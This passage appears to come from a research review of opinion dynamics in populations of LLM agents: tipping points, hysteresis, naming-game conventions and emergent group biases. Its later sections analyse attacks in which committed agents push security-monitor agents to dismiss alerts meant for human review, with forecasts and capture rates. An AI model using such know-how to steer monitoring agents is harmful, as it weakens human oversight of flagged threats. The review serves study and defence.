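### Adding committed agents and taking them away

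De Marzo and colleagues also tested whether temporarily adding committed agents, which support one opinion whatever the others do, could push a group past its tipping point. They added these agents to a group of 50 regular agents running on Gemma 3 27B, then removed them. In one test, 35 committed agents moved the group from "gender self-identification" to "biological sex classification", and it kept that opinion after they were removed. In another, 225 committed agents moved the group from renewable to non-renewable energy, but it returned to renewables after they were removed. The energy choice lies outside the metastable region.

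A system shows hysteresis when its state depends on its past as well as on present conditions. To map it, the experimenters gradually changed the number of committed agents from 30 on one side through zero to 30 on the other, and then back. The group switched opinion at a different point on the way back. Across all nine models, the switching points correlated strongly with those the theory predicted.

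The prediction takes only a small change to the earlier equation. Regular agents now respond to everyone they see, including the committed agents. If z is the number of committed agents divided by the number of regular ones, and s is 1 if they push A and −1 if they push B, the average opinion M over all agents satisfies

M = tanh[β(M + h)] + z(s − M)

For the second hypothetical model, this gives about 28 committed agents to push 50 regular agents from A to B. With any smaller number, including none, either majority can persist, so the group stays on B after the committed agents leave. About 8 committed agents for A are then enough to bring it back. "Irreversible", the word De Marzo and colleagues use for such shifts, therefore means only that the group does not return when the pressure stops. (Groups in a different task do recover after committed agents leave, as a later section describes.)

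De Marzo and colleagues' abstract refers to small numbers of adversarial agents, which is hard to reconcile with 35 among 50 regular agents, or 41% of the population. It is notable that they were still a minority, but an attacker would need to control a large part of the population. De Marzo and colleagues add that in some cases fewer than 10% are enough. In their formula, such a low threshold for leaving the default requires modest conformity and almost no bias. With conformity β = 1.5 and bias h = 0, for example, about five committed agents can tip 50 regular ones, but a group with h = 0 has no preference to act against. The threshold rises with the strength of the preference, so "misaligned" means least for the groups that are easiest to tip.

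But an attacker may not need that many agents, because an agent responds to the opinions it sees, and a few very active accounts can fill much of a message board. De Marzo and colleagues note that a minority could pass the tipping point this way without becoming a majority. Someone could even show a single agent an invented list of peers.

The gradual sweep has a possible weakness because measurement began just 50 update steps after each change in the number of committed agents. If each step updates one agent, as elsewhere in the study, about 36% of the 50 agents would not have had a turn by then. A group with only one stable state would then also switch later on the way back if it was slow to respond. The experiment in which committed agents arrive and leave is better evidence because it does not depend on comparing two sweeps.

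### Do other experiments find the same?

Okawa (2026) independently arrived at nearly the same equation in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*. Small groups of agents chose between two options, read one another's answers and chose again. Eleven models took part, and one of the tasks was to assign a set of jobs to a man's or a woman's name. At low temperature, a slight bias grew into near-unanimity within a few rounds. This supports the response curve, but De Marzo and colleagues warn about groups abandoning their own bias, whereas these groups came to follow theirs more strongly.

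Temperature had a large effect in these debates, which may not contradict the earlier finding, because Okawa tested temperatures up to 1.5 and De Marzo and colleagues stopped at 0.5. In two more realistic tasks, choosing investments and judging the answers of other models, lock-in was strongest at temperatures below 0.5. Groups that mixed GPT-4.1, Llama 405B and DeepSeek reached weaker consensus than groups of three identical agents. A mixture offers less protection if its models lean the same way, and De Marzo and colleagues found that most of their models' biases were positively correlated across the opinion pairs. Some of Okawa's fits, including those for GPT models on the task with names, had negative conformity, meaning that these agents leaned away from the majority.

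Hysteresis has also appeared in a second set-up. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) told agents how many of their ten peers had accepted a claim about tomorrow's temperature in Boston. The probability that an agent accepted the claim followed an S-shaped curve as that number rose. Near the threshold, under identical conditions, most agents in a group of 30 accepted the claim in some runs and few did in others. Once a group had agreed, it stayed in agreement after the experimenters withdrew the committed agents. The gap between the paths into and out of agreement was widest for the least plausible claim.

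Their agents knew whether they already held the belief, and answered a separate question about whether to keep it. Part of the persistence could therefore come from agents sticking to their own earlier answers, which the agents of De Marzo and colleagues could not do. The study also used only two small models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Its results on instructions may matter more for deployed systems. Agents given one character description accepted even implausible claims from a single peer, while agents given another never accepted any claim. The response function depends on both the model and its instructions, so a value of β measured under one prompt is little help in predicting how an agent will behave when a company has told it to be sceptical.

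### Fewer neighbours and gradual opinions

Each agent in the main experiment saw all the others, which is rare outside a laboratory. De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, placed agents on a square grid where each saw only the yes-or-no answers of its four nearest neighbours. Agreement came almost entirely from the models' own preference for one of the words. Even for the most conformist of the three small models, Llama 3.1 8B at the lowest temperature, the fitted values imply that an agent would still give its preferred answer about 94% of the time with all four neighbours against it. In the terms of De Marzo and colleagues, this is roughly β = 1.4 and h = 2. The boundary for h is 0.11, far below that value, so no contrary majority could last. But the prompt asked only which state the agent would like to have, without giving a topic, and De Nobili reports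 that other wordings can change the balance dramatically.

Whether a group has a tipping point also depends on the shape of the agents' response. In *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), agents hold a belief on a continuous scale and update it by a form of averaging. As committed agents rose from 5% to 40% of the group, the average opinion of the rest shifted smoothly, with no tipping point. A proof in the paper shows that this kind of update cannot produce one. On the earlier graph, averaging replaces the S-shaped curve with a straight line, which cannot cross a different straight line three times.

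Some real agents neither average their peers' opinions nor follow the majority. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured how eight models with up to 9 billion parameters revise a stated probability after hearing from one peer, and used the measurements to simulate 10,000 agents. Making up to 10% of them committed moved the final average by at most 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The committed agents instead prevented agreement. For Qwen2.5 3B, the share of runs that reached consensus fell from 90.7% to 16.7%. This counts against the idea that a few committed agents can win over any population, but it does not refute De Marzo and colleagues, whose formula often gives a required share of committed agents far above 10%.

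The two approaches also lead to different conclusions about whether it matters which agents are connected. In Dhayalkar's simulations, the network's connectivity explained almost none of the variation in the final average. Banerjee and Moghaddas found that a claim near the threshold spread to 67% of agents on average in a network of tight clusters, compared with 43% in a random network with the same number of links. This fits their S-shaped response, because an agent that needs to hear a claim from several peers is more likely to do so if its neighbours also talk to one another.

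### Questions with a better and a worse answer

*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) tested how far a majority can pull a model away from its own answer, using six recent models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model filled the blank in a sentence 100 times. It then chose between two words, first alone and then after reading that up to ten other participants had all chosen the word it picked less often. On most of the opinion pairs, neither answer is plainly wrong.

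With ten participants, the share of trials in which a model picked the majority's word rose by 49 percentage points if the model often produced that word itself. If the model had never produced the word but it was close in meaning to the model's favourite, the rise was 30 points. If the meaning was very different, there was no rise. These results suggest that a majority can still sway current models on close calls, but is much less likely to do so when its answer is far from the model's own.

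The majority in this test was always unanimous, yet its effect on plausible words grew from 22 points with one participant to 49 with ten, changing little after five. In a very small group, an agent's response therefore depends on how many others there are as well as how they split, so a curve fitted to groups of 50 may not hold for a team of three.

Results conflict on whether models follow a wrong majority when the right answer is obvious. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch found that people often misjudged the length of a line after hearing others give the same wrong answer. Dolan describes a version of this test by Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia, in which models that answered perfectly alone began to follow a wrong majority, especially when the others were presented as scientists or judges. But *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports that models almost never conformed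 in an Asch test that did not mention the experiment. When the prompt named the experiment, two Llama models still ignored the majority, while gpt-oss-120B started to conform.

Some models may therefore conform because they recognise what kind of experiment they are in. The prompt used by De Marzo and colleagues does not name an experiment, but it contains almost nothing except other agents' opinions, and a model could take that as a hint about what to do. De Marzo told Dolan that the earlier study with random letters had "no memory, no stakes, no correct answer", and argued that goals or rewards would probably make coordination easier. That argument applies to agents that gain by agreeing, whereas an agent that gains by being right has a reason to resist a wrong majority. Agents were not rewarded for being right on any of the 100 opinion pairs.

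## How memory and group size produce biases that single agents lack

De Marzo and colleagues used agents that had no memory but read everyone else's opinion, whereas agents in the naming game remember a few recent encounters and see nothing else of the group. Populations of language models still reach agreement in the naming game, sometimes on a word that their members had no preference for or even disfavored.

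### How the naming game works

Researchers have used the naming game since the 1990s to study how a group can come to share a word without anyone choosing it for them. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had language models play it. Each step goes as follows:

1. Software picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent reads the rules and its own memory, then picks a word from a list without seeing the other's choice.
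3. If the words match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
4. Each agent's memory records both words and the payoff, and drops the oldest encounter once it holds more than five.

The prompt describes a game of 100 rounds between "Player 1" and "Player 2". It doesn't mention a population or that the partner changes, and players get no points for agreement across the whole group. In the first experiments, the words were single letters, which the software listed in a new random order each time.

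Flint Ashery and colleagues measured how Llama 3.1 70B responds to each short history when the letters are Q and M, so a game can be followed by hand. With an empty memory, the model picked M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, statistically indistinguishable from an even split. Suppose agents 1 and 2 meet and pick Q and M, while agents 3 and 4 meet and both pick M. The first pair loses points and the second pair gains them.

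In their second encounter, agents nearly always repeat a word that matched and switch after a mismatch. If agent 1 meets agent 3, agent 1 switches to M (95.1% probability) and agent 3 repeats M (99.0%), so they match. If agent 2 meets agent 4, agent 2 switches to Q (99.5%) and agent 4 repeats M, so they do not match.

A group that followed this rule perfectly would never agree. Two agents that fail to match swap letters, so the number of agents on each letter stays the same and the lone Q passes from one agent to the next. The group can agree only if agents depart from the rule, and they do so at different rates for the two letters. An agent that has matched on M and then met a Q switches to Q 84.1% of the time, while one that has matched on Q and then met an M switches to M 93.6% of the time. An agent that has failed with M and then with Q goes back to M 84.8% of the time, but one that has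 failed with Q and then with M goes back to Q only 45.1% of the time.

This asymmetry is enough to bias a group of two. Two agents that only meet each other have about a 50% chance of choosing different words at first, after which they usually swap words and fail again. Multiplying the measured probabilities gives a 47% chance that they then match on M and a 7% chance that they match on Q. Over all possible histories, the pair reaches its first match within three rounds on M in 48% of cases and on Q in 30%, although each agent's first choice was split nearly evenly between the two words.

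### What groups of 24 agents settled on

The main experiments used 24 agents and four models: Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When agents could choose from ten letters, those in each group settled on a single letter, whichever model they ran. Llama 3 groups also did so with 200 agents, and with all 26 letters.

The experimenters then cut the list to Q and M and ran 40 games per model. In a separate test, they started groups in full agreement on one letter and added agents committed to the other. The table shows how the games ended and how many committed agents it took to overturn agreement on each letter.

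| Model | Games ending on M | Games ending on Q | Committed agents to overturn M | Committed agents to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 36 | 4 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Llama 3 70B | 40 | 0 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40 | 0 | 10 of 24 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 | 14 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |

None of the models had a statistically significant preference in its first choice, so Flint Ashery and colleagues conclude that interaction can create a bias. In the classical version of the game, even a slight individual preference decides the outcome, but a preference too small to detect doesn't explain Llama 3's results. Its first choices leaned slightly towards Q (2,565 to 2,435), but all 40 games ended on M.

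The evidence for Claude is weaker than the paper suggests. Forty flips of a fair coin give a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time. The thresholds in Claude's row are also equal, as one would expect if neither letter had much of an advantage. Llama 3 groups choosing between F and J ended on F in 24 of 40 games, which is well within the range of chance, though the paper counts it as a collective bias.

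The thresholds range from 2% to 67% of the group, and at 67% the committed agents are a majority. Experiments with people found a threshold of about 25%. The 2% figure is one agent among 48, from only three runs with a shorter memory. For the other models, a takeover counted only if it happened within 30 population rounds (a population round is as many encounters as there are agents), so slower takeovers would count as failures. The zero for Llama 3.1 means that groups that fully agreed on Q switched to M without any committed agents.

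The training that turns a raw language model into an assistant may contribute to these biases, but it can't be their only source. The experimenters repeated the measurements on a version of Llama 3.1 without that training, using two random strings as words. Its first choices were split almost evenly between the strings (50.6% for one), but by the second encounter it favoured one string 63% of the time on average.

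### Strengthening, creating and reversing a preference

Flint and colleagues replaced the letters with eleven pairs of socially loaded words, such as "man" and "woman", and compared four models: GPT-4o, Phi-4, QwQ-32B and Llama 3.1 70B. They ran 1,000 games of 24 agents with each model on each pair.

Llama groups show all three effects that Flint and colleagues found. Individual Llama agents prefer "Mexican" to "American", and groups strengthen this preference. Individual agents are neutral between "White" and "African", but groups favour "African". Groups reverse the individual preference between "straight" and "gay", as the first section described. Flint and colleagues counted a model as neutral only if the probability of its first choice was within about one percentage point of 50%. They read this probability directly from the model's output instead of estimating it from samples, so an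 undetected individual preference is less likely here.

All four models had nearly the same individual preference between "her" and "his", but Phi and QwQ groups settled on "her" while GPT and Llama groups settled on "his". Comparing only the models' first choices would have missed this difference.

When agents in the classical naming game have a fixed preference, the game can strengthen that preference but cannot create or reverse one. The agents follow simple rules. A listener that recognises a word drops all others from its list, and a listener that doesn't recognise the word adds it. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) identifies two ways language models break these rules. They sometimes reject a word already on their list, and sometimes replace the whole list with a new word.

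### Replacing the model with a lookup table

One population round with 10,000 agents takes 20,000 model calls, and a game can last many rounds. To avoid making that many calls, Flint and colleagues asked the model about every possible memory once and stored the answers.

This is feasible because the memory is so small. One encounter between two agents with two words can go four ways, so a memory of up to five encounters has 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 possible states. For each state, the experimenters took the scores that the model gave to the two allowed words just before it answered, and converted them into probabilities:

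P(word) = e^(w/T) / (e^(w₁/T) + e^(w₂/T))

Here w is the score of the word in question, w₁ and w₂ are the scores of the two words, and T is the temperature, set to 0.5. A simulated agent looks up its current memory in the table and draws a word with the stored probability.

To check the table, Flint and colleagues had Phi-4 answer in full 1,000 times for each of 64 memories. The answers differed significantly from the stored probabilities for four memories, where about three would be expected by chance at the 5% level. They also compared whole games played by live models with simulated games, using two word pairs for Phi-4 and one for Llama, and found close agreement at several group sizes. These checks are reassuring, but they cover only three of the 44 combinations of model and word pair, and the results for thousands of agents come from simulation alone.

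The table contains only one model's answers to one prompt at a time, so everything needed to produce the collective bias is already in the individual agent. A test with an empty memory misses it because it covers only one of 1,365 possible memory states. Testing more states isn't enough unless the tester also knows how often each one occurs. In the letter experiments, Llama 3.1 agents picked M slightly less than half the time after one encounter, averaged over the four possible memories. Based on that average, one would expect the groups to settle on Q, but they always settled on M.

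### Two agents, six agents, ten thousand agents

Flint and colleagues used the lookup tables to vary group size while keeping everything else fixed. According to Quadir's announcement of the study for City St George's, University of London, the groups ranged from two agents to a million.

Larger groups were more predictable for every model and word pair. When GPT agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of agreements that were on "African" rose steadily:

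| Agents in the group | Agreements on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

Ten agents would still settle on "White" in more than a quarter of games, so a pilot with ten agents would show far more variety than a deployment with a thousand.

The group size at which the outcome becomes certain varies widely. Llama groups of two or more agents always agree on the same word when choosing between "short" and "tall". QwQ groups choosing between "Black" and "White" remain somewhat unpredictable up to about 10,000 agents. The reversal from "straight" to "gay" among Llama agents occurs only in groups of at least six, so a test with five would miss it.

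Chance matters less in a large group, just as it does in a large opinion poll. If N agents each first choose between two words with equal probability, the share that picks a given word typically misses 50% by about 50/√N percentage points. That is 25 points for four agents, 10 for 24 and half a point for 10,000. The asymmetry in how agents respond to their memories doesn't shrink this way. In a small group, a lucky start can fill most memories with one word within a few rounds, before the asymmetry has had much effect. This also helps explain the late reversal, because small groups agree quickly and so tend to follow their members' first choices. Larger groups take longer to agree, so responses to past encounters have time to outweigh the first choices.

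### The equation for a very large group

In the limit of an infinitely large group, luck disappears and an equation gives the outcome. If x_k is the share of agents whose memory is in state k, then

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j)

P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent in state i ends up in state k after meeting an agent in state j. Such a meeting happens with probability x_i x_j, so the double sum adds up all the agents that arrive in state k. The term −x_k subtracts those that were in it before, since each encounter rewrites an agent's memory. This is another mean-field approximation, but it tracks the share of agents in every memory state, while the equation in the previous section tracked only the size of the majority.

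A fixed point is a set of shares that no longer changes. The two simplest are full agreement on either word, where every memory contains only that word. These are fixed points if an agent with such a memory always repeats the word. To find out whether each agreement would last, Flint and colleagues calculated the largest eigenvalue of the linearised equation, which is negative if a few deviating memories would die out rather than multiply.

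For Llama, the number is 0.255 for "straight" and −0.060 for "gay", so any small disturbance breaks agreement on "straight" but not on "gay". For "less" and "more", both numbers are positive, and large Llama groups never settle on either word.

GPT's choice between "White" and "African" is different, because both numbers are negative (−0.616 and −0.918) and either agreement could last. Large groups end on "African" only because they start with empty memories. By the same theory, a thousand GPT agents whose memories were already full of "White" should stay with "White". The 100% in the table above therefore describes groups that start with empty memories, and a population that inherits memories from earlier work may end differently.

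The equation also assumes that any agent can meet any other. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, used the same lookup tables on networks of 1,000 to 100,000 agents. They examined 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, and in 40 of them the same word won on every network. Both exceptions involved GPT models. In one, fully connected groups of 10,000 or more always settled on "she" over "he", but when each agent had only four fixed partners, "he" won 95% of games with 10,000 agents and all games with 100,000. A word that always wins in a fully connected group can therefore lose on another network, though this was rare. The network had a larger effect on how many committed agents were needed to overturn an agreement. On the network with the most uneven distribution of connections, the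 median share needed was 3% if they held the best-connected positions and 35% if they held the worst-connected ones.

### Do the models just know the game?

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) objected that the software in the original experiments makes agreement trivial by trimming an agent's word list after a match. They also objected that the models' training data covers such games, so the models may be repeating known results. When given the rules, most of the 14 models they tested identified a coordination game and said that the best move after a match is to repeat the matching word. The models were less accurate at predicting the whole group's behaviour.

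In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) argue that every model they asked treated the game as having a single opponent. If agents stuck to their first successful word, as the models recommend, different pairs would settle on different words and the group would never agree. They also point out that, contrary to textbook play, some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned a shared word unprompted.

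The reply is convincing about bias, because knowing the game gives an agent no reason to choose M over Q. The first objection does not apply to the later simulations, where memory consists of the last five encounters, with nothing removed. The dispute about agreement itself is harder to settle, since a model that has read about coordination games may well adapt to its partners more readily.

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, offers some independent evidence that groups of agents form conventions. Of the findings from tests of twelve open-weight models, Bin Tareaf classed only this one as robust. But the agents had all read the names in the same order, which gave them a shared starting preference. When each agent got its own shuffled list, seven of eight models took one and a half to two and a half times as long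 to agree, and the eighth no longer agreed reliably. Flint Ashery and colleagues had shuffled their lists from the start, so a shared order can't explain their results.

### Words without consequences

A more serious limitation is that the game rewards agents for choosing the same word, and their choice has no other consequence. The pressure to agree is also stronger than in many real tasks, where an agent may do well by holding out for a better answer.

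Flint and colleagues accept most of this. They define misalignment within the coordination process and write that it does not directly correspond to a departure from human values. They make no claim about which word a group ought to choose, and they warn that the stored probabilities are specific to this task and might differ in a richer one. The effects persisted under changes to the payoffs, memory length and temperature. When agents also gave short reasons for their choices, groups still created biases, which grew with group size, but whether they would also reverse a preference needs more testing.

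The 2025 preprint predicted similar size effects in collusion, deception and cooperation, while the published paper says only that nobody can assume such effects are negligible without testing. The evidence supports only the weaker claim. The thresholds of two, six and 10,000 agents are specific to particular models choosing between particular words, and they would probably change with the prompt. The mechanism is more likely to carry over to choices that an agent's instructions leave open, such as which of two equally acceptable labels to put on a customer's file. Nothing in that task counteracts a small asymmetry in how the model responds to its recent history, so a large population could settle on the same label every time.

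## Predicting a population under pressure, and whether it recovers

Given the lookup tables for the naming game, one could object to testing populations at all. If a language model's answer depends only on the text it reads, testing a single model on the right texts should be enough. An agent follows a majority because of what its prompt contains, and a tester can write that prompt without running any other agents.

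Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, make the best case for this view. They simulated social networks of 1,000 agents running on Mistral 7B, a small open model. Each agent read a political post, saw how many of the accounts it followed had shared it, and decided whether to share it too. They also asked a single agent the same question 200 times for every combination of how many accounts it followed and how many of those had shared the post. Simulations that drew each decision from the measured sharing rates closely matched the live populations, including how many initial sharers a post needed to reach most of the network.

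As Baumann and Starnini note, this agreement is expected if the measurements record everything the agents respond to. Leaving out one variable, the number of accounts, made the forecasts inaccurate. When 2 of 10 accounts had shared a post, an agent shared it at most 1% of the time, but when 20 of 100 had, the rate was between 20% and 94%, depending on the post. A tester who recorded only the fraction would treat these situations as the same. Forecasts that ignored the number of accounts usually overestimated how easily posts would spread, though in one case they failed to predict that a post would reach most of the network. Covering every combination took about two million queries per post, for agents with no memory and a one-sentence role description.

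The tester also has to choose the right kind of interaction. Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, measured how far an agent's opinion, on a scale from 0 to 100, follows the number that one neighbour states. For each point by which the neighbour's opinion changed, DeepSeek V4 Pro moved by 0.43 points and Claude Opus 4.8 by 0.15. But in written discussions among six agents, Claude agents converged and DeepSeek agents stayed far apart, the opposite of what those figures would suggest. Measuring how strongly a group's written arguments pull on one agent worked better, predicting convergence across 16 models with a correlation of magnitude 0.70. This also tests a single agent, so Yang's result supports the objection as long as the tester picks a matching context.

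A tester can therefore measure agents' responses without running a population, but it is harder to know which situations the agents will meet and how often. A simulation could work this out for the naming game, where agents have short memories. An agent that reads pages of other agents' prose has too many possible contexts to list, so the tester has to guess which ones will come up or run the population and observe them. Even a short run can help. For groups of Qwen agents, Itkin found that a simple model fitted to three observed rounds forecast the remaining rounds better than a more detailed model of neighbours' influence that used those three rounds only to adjust its baseline.

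### Two alerts and twelve agents

Magistrali and Shani, whose security monitors appeared in the first section, compared invented contexts with observed ones. Each of their agents reads an alert about a data transfer and either escalates it for human review or dismisses it as harmless. A population has 12 agents running on Llama 3.1 8B, all of which see the same alert throughout a run. In each round, software draws 12 random pairs, and the agents in each pair choose without seeing each other's current choice. Each agent remembers its last five encounters, including both choices and the partner's role. The prompt offers the same payoffs for matching as in the naming game, so the pressure to agree comes from the instructions.

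The experimenters wrote six versions of the alert, with increasingly strong evidence that the transfer was harmless. An isolated agent dismissed the alert 1% of the time when this evidence was weakest and 89% of the time when it was strongest. At both ends of this range, populations settled near the isolated agent's preference.

Two alerts in the middle differ only in a minor log line. The line is missing in one alert, while in the other it arrived late and matches the records, which is slightly better evidence for dismissal.

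| Share of decisions that dismiss the alert | Missing line | Late line |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated agent, "escalate" listed first | 40% | 32% |
| Isolated agent, "dismiss" listed first | 37% | 37% |
| Isolated agent, average of both orders | 39% | 34% |
| Population of 12 | 26% | 54% |

The gap between the two alerts is 0.043 for an isolated agent and 0.28 in the opposite direction for the population. This comparison somewhat overstates the effect, because the populations always saw "escalate" first and ran at a temperature of 0.7, while the isolated figures are for a temperature of 1. Converting the isolated figures to the population's conditions gives 36% and 25%, a gap of 0.11, and the population still reverses the order. Neither choice is clearly wrong for these alerts, so the result shows that interaction can greatly change a borderline judgment, but not that it makes agents break a rule.

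### Forecasting an attack from quiet logs

After 15 rounds, the experimenters replaced some of the agents with committed agents that always dismiss. In the main tests, these agents also gave a fixed justification in the name of a senior analyst. Magistrali and Shani forecast how often the remaining regular agents would dismiss the alert, using only logs from before any attack:

1. Estimate the response function. Sort the logged decisions by d, the number of dismissals among the five partner choices that the agent remembers. The average dismissal probability for each d is g(d).
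2. Add the committed agents. If regular agents dismiss with probability m, and k of the N agents always dismiss, then a random partner dismisses with probability φ = (k + (N − k − 1)m) / (N − 1).
3. Average over memories. If the five remembered choices are independent, d follows a binomial distribution, and regular agents will dismiss with probability F(m) = Σ C(5, d) φ^d (1 − φ)^(5−d) g(d), where the sum runs from d = 0 to 5 and C(5, d) is the number of ways to place d dismissals in five slots.
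4. Solve F(m) = m. At this fixed point, the regular agents' choices produce the memories that lead them to keep choosing at the same rate.

For the missing-line alert, g is 0.208 with no remembered dismissals and rises to 0.223, 0.266, 0.347, 0.490 and 0.661 with one through five. Without committed agents, the solution is m = 0.245, close to the 26% in the table. With six committed agents, the solution is m = 0.477 and φ is 0.76, so an agent remembers 3.8 dismissals on average.

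The main test used the late-line alert. Magistrali and Shani recorded their forecasts before the attacks, and ran each attack four times.

| Committed agents among 12 | Forecast | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59.9% | 60.6% |
| 4 | 65.4% | 65.8% |
| 5 | 68.0% | 68.5% |

(These forecasts used a simpler version of step 2 that counts an agent among its own possible partners. The version above does about equally well.)

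The average error is 0.6 percentage points. Magistrali and Shani counted an error of at most 5 points as a success, which was a much easier standard to meet. Guessing 65% every time would have passed, with an average error of 2.9 points. Assuming that agents ignore their peers would have given an average error of 11 points. Magistrali and Shani had already seen attacks with one, three and six committed agents when they chose this type of model, although they did not fit it to those results. The accuracy was also partly luck, because some errors offset each other. With two committed agents, for example, regular agents responded more strongly to their memories than expected from the logs, and the binomial assumption erred in the opposite direction.

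A forecast from synthetic histories was less accurate. The experimenters showed a single agent histories with different numbers and orders of dismissals, then simulated a population from its answers. For the late-line alert, the simulated dismissal rate was 18 percentage points too high even without an attack.

This failure does not refute the objection in principle. When other agents' reasons are hidden and nobody is attacking, an agent has only 1,024 possible full memories, and a table of the model's answers to all of them should reproduce the population, as similar tables did for the naming game. The error probably came from how the experimenters chose or grouped the histories, rather than from a property that only groups have. Logs are useful in practice because they contain the histories that occur, in the right proportions, without anyone having to think of them. Few logs were needed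 here. The 12 quiet runs contain 4,320 decisions in total, and any balanced selection of three runs would have kept all three forecasts within 5 points.

Logs have the same weakness when an attack creates situations that are rare in quiet operation. In the example with the missing-line alert and six committed agents, regular agents dismissed the alert about 58% of the time over 30 rounds, while the forecast was 48%. The quiet logs for this alert included only 97 decisions by agents that remembered four dismissals and 11 by agents that remembered five, and none of the committed agents' arguments. In another test on this alert, three committed agents raised dismissals by 21 points when they argued and by 7 when they stayed silent, so counting dismissals misses much of their influence.

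### Larger groups, visible reasons and an explicit rule

Magistrali and Shani used the same quiet logs from 12 agents to forecast populations of 24 and 48. With half the agents committed, the forecast was about 71% at every size, and the measured rates were 69% for 12 agents, 68% for 24 and 67% for 48. The share of committed agents mattered much more than their number. All ten forecasts across sizes and attack strengths were within 5 points of the measured rates, but every one was too high. Counting two repeat experiments, 8 of 12 results fell below the model's predicted 95% range. The larger populations ran on different hardware and software from the quiet runs, which explains about a quarter of the error under attack.

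Letting agents read one another's reasons might help them resist, but dismissal rates during the attack were only 6 points lower with visible reasons. With the missing-line alert and three arguing committed agents, the rate rose from 26% before the attack to 47% during it when regular agents' reasons were hidden, and fell from 43% to 41% when their partners could read them. Most of the 23-point difference between these changes arose because visible reasons had already raised dismissals before the attack.

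A stricter experiment on the late-line alert separated the two effects. The experimenters continued running each population both with and without six committed agents, and added a condition in which random words replaced the regular agents' reasons. They called a population captured if at least three-quarters of its regular agents dismissed the alert for three rounds in a row.

| Text that accompanies regular agents' choices | Dismissals, no attack | Dismissals, attack | Captured under attack |
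|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9% | 69.9% | 6 of 6 runs |
| Genuine reasons | 62.0% | 64.8% | 6 of 6 runs |
| Random words | 37.1% | 51.0% | 1 of 6 runs |

With genuine reasons, the attack raised dismissals by only 2.8 points, compared with 14 in the other two conditions. Yet all six populations with genuine reasons reached capture, and five of the six also did so without an attack. A developer who measured only the effect of the attack would choose genuine reasons as a defence, even though they bring the population closer to capture from the start. It is unclear why random words made agents more cautious.

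An explicit rule made much more difference. In one version of the task, a policy required agents to keep an alert open if any required audit record was missing, and one record was missing. An isolated agent dismissed this alert less than 0.2% of the time, and a population without committed agents did so about 1.1% of the time. With six silent committed agents, the rate was still 1.1%, and the forecast from invented single-agent histories was almost exactly right, so a single-model test would have been adequate here. When the six agents argued, the rate rose to 4.9%, while the forecast from quiet logs was about 1%. The rate was still low, but more than four times the rate without an attack.

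### Why this population tends to recover

To study recovery, Magistrali and Shani attacked populations with six committed agents for either 5 or 30 rounds, then replaced the attackers with new regular agents with empty memories. They ran each version eight times with the late-line alert. Near the end of the attack, regular agents dismissed 70% of the time in the short version and 66% in the long one. After 30 rounds of recovery, both averages were 53%, compared with 53% and 54% before the attack. However, only five of the eight runs in each version ended within 5 percentage points of their own starting level.

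In another test, the experimenters removed the attackers without replacing them. All four populations left the captured state within nine rounds but entered it again about 50 rounds after the removal. These relapses may have been due to chance rather than a lasting effect of the attack. With only six agents left, random swings were larger, and some unattacked populations also crossed the threshold.

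De Marzo and colleagues found that some of their groups kept the committed agents' opinion after those agents had left. The slope of the response map F can explain why some groups kept it and others did not. Two stable states require a slope above 1 somewhere, as with their tanh curve, whose steepest slope is β. If the slope is below 1 everywhere, every update brings a previously attacked population closer to one that was not attacked, until no difference remains.

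For the alert task, the slope of F can be at most five times the largest step in g, because an agent remembers five choices. With the late-line alert, the largest step is about 0.181, which gives a bound of 0.904. Because this is below 1, the population in the model has only one stable state and returns to it when the attackers leave. Without attackers, the slope at the resting point is 0.466, so each update roughly halves a disturbance.

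The estimate of the bound is uncertain. The largest step depends on only 185 decisions by agents that remembered five dismissals. When Magistrali and Shani resampled their logs, the 95% interval ran from 0.783 to 1.021. Because the interval includes 1, the bound does not rule out a second stable state. The bound is cautious, though, because it treats the steepest step as if it applied everywhere. Within the range of dismissal rates that the fitted response can produce, the steepest slope without attackers was about 0.61, and it stayed below 1 in every resample.

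Logs from quiet periods could also miss a second stable state. Magistrali and Shani tested their method on an artificial population they had designed to have two stable states. When the logs covered the steep part of the population's response curve, the method correctly forecast that a shift would last. When the logs missed that part, the method produced a flat curve with no sign of a second state. Logs from a real population that has always stayed near one state may also miss the steep part.

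The two studies differ in several ways at once, so it is not clear which difference accounts for recovery in one and persistence in the other:

- **Model.** The lasting shift occurred with Gemma 3 27B. When De Marzo and colleagues gave the same pair of opinions to Llama 3.1 8B, the model in the alert task, its groups returned to their preferred side from every start.
- **Task.** The alert gives agents evidence to weigh, while the opinion experiment gave them two labels and no reason to choose either. Only the alert task rewarded matching.
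- **Memory.** The monitors remember five encounters, including their own choices. The agents of De Marzo and colleagues had no memory but saw everyone's current opinion.
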